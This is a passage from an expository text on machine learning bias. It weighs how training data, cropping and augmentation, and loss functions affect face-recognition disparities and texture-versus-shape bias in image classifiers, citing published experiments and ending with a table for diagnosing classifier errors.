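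Part of the gap in face recognition accuracy between women and men comes from the pictures being compared, rather than from the training photographs or the learner. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports a test of a widely used recognition network on mugshots. In most pictures of women, the visible face filled 25–45% of the image, compared with 45–70% for men, because women tended to have smaller faces and hairstyles that covered more of them. The researchers masked the areas that were rarely visible in women's pictures, then paired each picture of a woman with one of a man that showed nearly the same region.

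After this change, women's false non-match rate was the same as men's or slightly lower, among both African American and white people. The researchers did not retrain the network, which had trained on a dataset with fewer women than men. The original pictures of women contained less information about the face, like the tightly cropped photographs in the feathers example, so even the best possible classifier might have made more errors on them. Women still had more false matches than men, so the visible area of the face does not explain the whole difference in error rates.

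The same review describes a test of whether dark skin itself causes false matches. If it did, pairs of different African American men that a network scored as most similar should include darker skin more often than typical pairs do. The researchers found no clear difference in tests of two networks.

### Different learners, the same faces

Gwilliam and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 with each of four loss functions on one racial category at a time. Three of these add a term or a margin to the standard loss to group photographs of the same person more tightly or separate different people more clearly. The table shows the variance in accuracy across the four test groups, calculated from the published accuracies.

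| Training method | Trained on African faces only | Trained on Caucasian faces only |
|---|---|---|
| CenterLoss | 3.4 | 28.1 |
| Standard loss | 7.2 | 37.9 |
| SphereFace | 9.0 | 45.9 |
| ArcFace | 14.6 | 42.2 |

The differences within each column come from the learner, and those within each row come from the data. Both are large. CenterLoss gave the most even results but was less accurate. After training on African faces, it averaged 73% across the four groups, compared with 81% for ArcFace.

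Gwilliam and colleagues regard data as the determining factor, and changing the photographs has the larger effect here. But training on a single race changes the data drastically, while all four learners shared an architecture. The size of each effect depends on which datasets and learners researchers compare, so there may be no general answer to LeCun's question of whether data are the main source of bias.

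Albiero and colleagues similarly kept the same balanced photographs and changed the loss used in training. With a standard loss, the network accepted 97.6% of genuine pairs for African American men and 84.3% for African American women. With a newer loss that combines several kinds of margin, it accepted 99.9% and 99.6%. The gap shrank from 13.3 percentage points to 0.3, though the network still rejected genuine pairs more than three times as often for women as for men. On harder photographs of celebrities, the newer loss did not reduce the gap, which was 17.7 points compared with 16.3 for the standard loss.

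### Larger and stylised training sets

Adding more photographs of the same kind does not correct a skew, but larger collections are often more varied too. *Do machines see like humans?* (Geirhos, 2022) describes a comparison of people and recent models on distorted images. The amount of training data mattered more than the type of model. Standard models trained on extremely large datasets matched or exceeded human accuracy on distortions they had not seen in training, and to some extent they made errors on the same images as people.

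This suggests that data can reduce perceptual bias, but comparing collections does not separate the effect of size from that of variety. Researchers could separate them by training one learner on random samples of different sizes from a single collection. Larger datasets also do not remove every difference from human vision. Feather and colleagues found that metamers generated from the late stages of networks trained on larger datasets were still unrecognisable to humans.

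The kind of data developers add also matters. Gwilliam and colleagues added 12,500 photographs from one racial category to a face dataset, either as five photographs of each of 2,500 people already in the dataset or as ten photographs of each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of people already in the dataset raised accuracy more in all but one comparison.

Stylising a training set makes it less representative of the world. Geirhos and colleagues blamed ImageNet for the preference for texture because stylised training raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%. That result shows that the network can classify by outline when texture is useless, but not that ImageNet misrepresented the world, because real elephants do have wrinkled grey skin. A learner would switch to outlines on stylised images whether it had relied too much on texture or given it the right weight. The switch also does not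 prove that the network learned to use the arrangement of whole objects, since stylised training made little or no difference in the visual anagram test.

### Cropping the same photographs

Training procedures usually alter a photograph each time the network receives it. The standard ImageNet procedure crops a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the photograph and resizes it to a fixed size. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) suspected that this encourages reliance on texture, because a crop can cut off an object's outline and still show its surface. They trained four networks with random crops and again with centre crops, then tested them on Geirhos and colleagues' cue-conflict images.

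| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

All four networks preferred texture less after training on centre crops, although the collection of photographs was the same.

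The feathers example shows how cropping could have this effect. In the representative set, 970 photographs show a bird's feathers and body. Another 55 show feathers alone, and 10 of these are of birds and 45 are not, so "not a bird" is the best answer for feathers alone. Suppose random crops cut the body out of some of the 970 photographs but leave the feathers. If this happens to 36 of them (less than 4%), most of the images with feathers alone are of birds, and the best answer changes to "bird". A learner that made perfect use of the crops would mislabel boas in whole photographs.

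Centre crops also lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 percentage points, so this experiment does not show that the networks had relied too much on texture. Accuracy may have dropped because centre crops lack the variety of random crops, which helps prevent overfitting.

Other alterations provide better evidence of excess reliance on texture. When the researchers randomly distorted colours and blurred images during training, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 30.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at about 77%. At least part of its original preference for texture therefore did not help it on those photographs. When they also added noise, used larger crops, altered images more often and trained for longer, shape bias reached 62.2%. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 71.1%.

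The researchers also compared training objectives. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to match altered copies of the same image, produced a ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. However, SimCLR alters images strongly, and a network trained with labels and the same alterations had a shape bias of 40.4%. SimCLR's apparent advantage therefore came from the alterations rather than the objective.

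Architecture also affected shape bias, which differed by 17 points between VGG-16 and AlexNet with random crops. But replacing the convolutions in ResNet-50 with a form of attention only slightly reduced its shape bias, from 23.2% to 20.2%.

In another experiment, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained new networks on cue-conflict images, some to name the shape and others the texture. When the images were large letters made of smaller letters, AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The researchers infer that the preference for texture comes from training on ImageNet rather than from the networks' inductive bias. But a network may be able to learn a cue and still neglect it when another cue also works. The experiments with equally informative cues tested that situation, and the networks did prefer some cues to others.

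### Where data and learner overlap

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith conclude that the statistics of the training data are the most important influence on texture bias. Yet their main experiments kept the same photographs and changed how the training procedure altered them. If the training procedure belongs to the learner, as in the definition used here, the same results show how much the learner matters. The modern training recipe that Burgert and colleagues tested on ResNet-50 is also hard to classify, because it mixes and erases parts of the images. Researchers can accurately attribute such effects to either the data or the learner, as long as they say whether "data" means the stored photographs or the altered images that reach the network.

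In other cases, an error requires a particular combination of data and learner. When Albiero and colleagues trained a network with the newer loss on balanced photographs from VGGFace2, a collection of faces from the web, it accepted only 0.01% of genuine pairs among the celebrity photographs. Networks trained on the same data with the two older losses accepted 19–34%. The newer loss also worked with a cleaner collection, even one reduced to the same number of people as VGGFace2. The researchers suspect that VGGFace2 contains mislabelled photographs and that the newer loss is more sensitive to them. Either cleaning the data or changing the loss might have prevented the failure, so success with one of these remedies would not have identified a single cause.

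A third kind of overlap arises when one model creates training images for another. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) returned to training sets in which several cues always indicate the same label. With ordinary training, all 100 of their networks relied on colour in simple drawings, on ethnicity in one set of faces and on pale skin in another.

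The researchers then trained an image generator on the same pictures. It produced some combinations of cues that were missing from the training set, such as young girls, although all the girls and women in that set were older. The researchers trained new networks to label the real images correctly but to label the generated ones differently from one another. At most 11% of the networks switched away from colour, 23% from ethnicity and 9% from pale skin, and accuracy on images like the original ones usually fell.

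The networks' new images came from a generator trained only on the old ones, and the training objective also changed. The experiment shows that developers can weaken a preference without collecting more photographs, though the preference persisted in most networks.

### Diagnosing an error

When a classifier labels a boa "bird", a developer should first look at the image the network receives after any resizing and cropping. If people cannot identify the boa in that image either, the image may not contain enough information, and a clearer picture may help more than retraining. This check would have been useful for the mugshots in which hair covered much of the face.

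If the image is clear, the developer can compare the training photographs with those in use and retrain the same learner on a set that better matches the photographs in use. A fair comparison also needs a control set with the same number of added photographs of the old kind, because more data alone might improve the results. The developer can then keep the photographs fixed and train other learners, each several times from different starting weights.

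| What the developer changes | If errors fall | If errors do not fall |
|---|---|---|
| The training images, to match those in use | The original images were probably skewed | The images may already have been representative, or the learner may not use what they added |
| The learner, tested on more images like those in training | The first learner missed information that the images contained | Both learners may have the same fault, or the images may not contain enough information |
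| The training images, to make a cue uninformative | The learner can manage without the cue | The learner may be using a related cue that nobody labelled |

The test images in the second row matter because a new learner that does better only on a different kind of image may just have a bias that suits those images. On the coloured digits, for example, spectral decoupling improved test accuracy by steering the network away from a cue that had been more predictive in training.

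The third row describes balanced and stylised training sets. Their success does not show that the original data were skewed or that the learner relied too much on the cue. To check for overreliance, the developer would also have to test the retrained classifier on ordinary photographs. If it makes fewer errors there too, the original classifier relied too much on the cue. If it makes more, the cue may have been useful, though unusual training images can also lower accuracy for other reasons.

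If neither better images nor a different learner helps on its own, the developer should still try both together, because better images may have no effect until the learner changes too.
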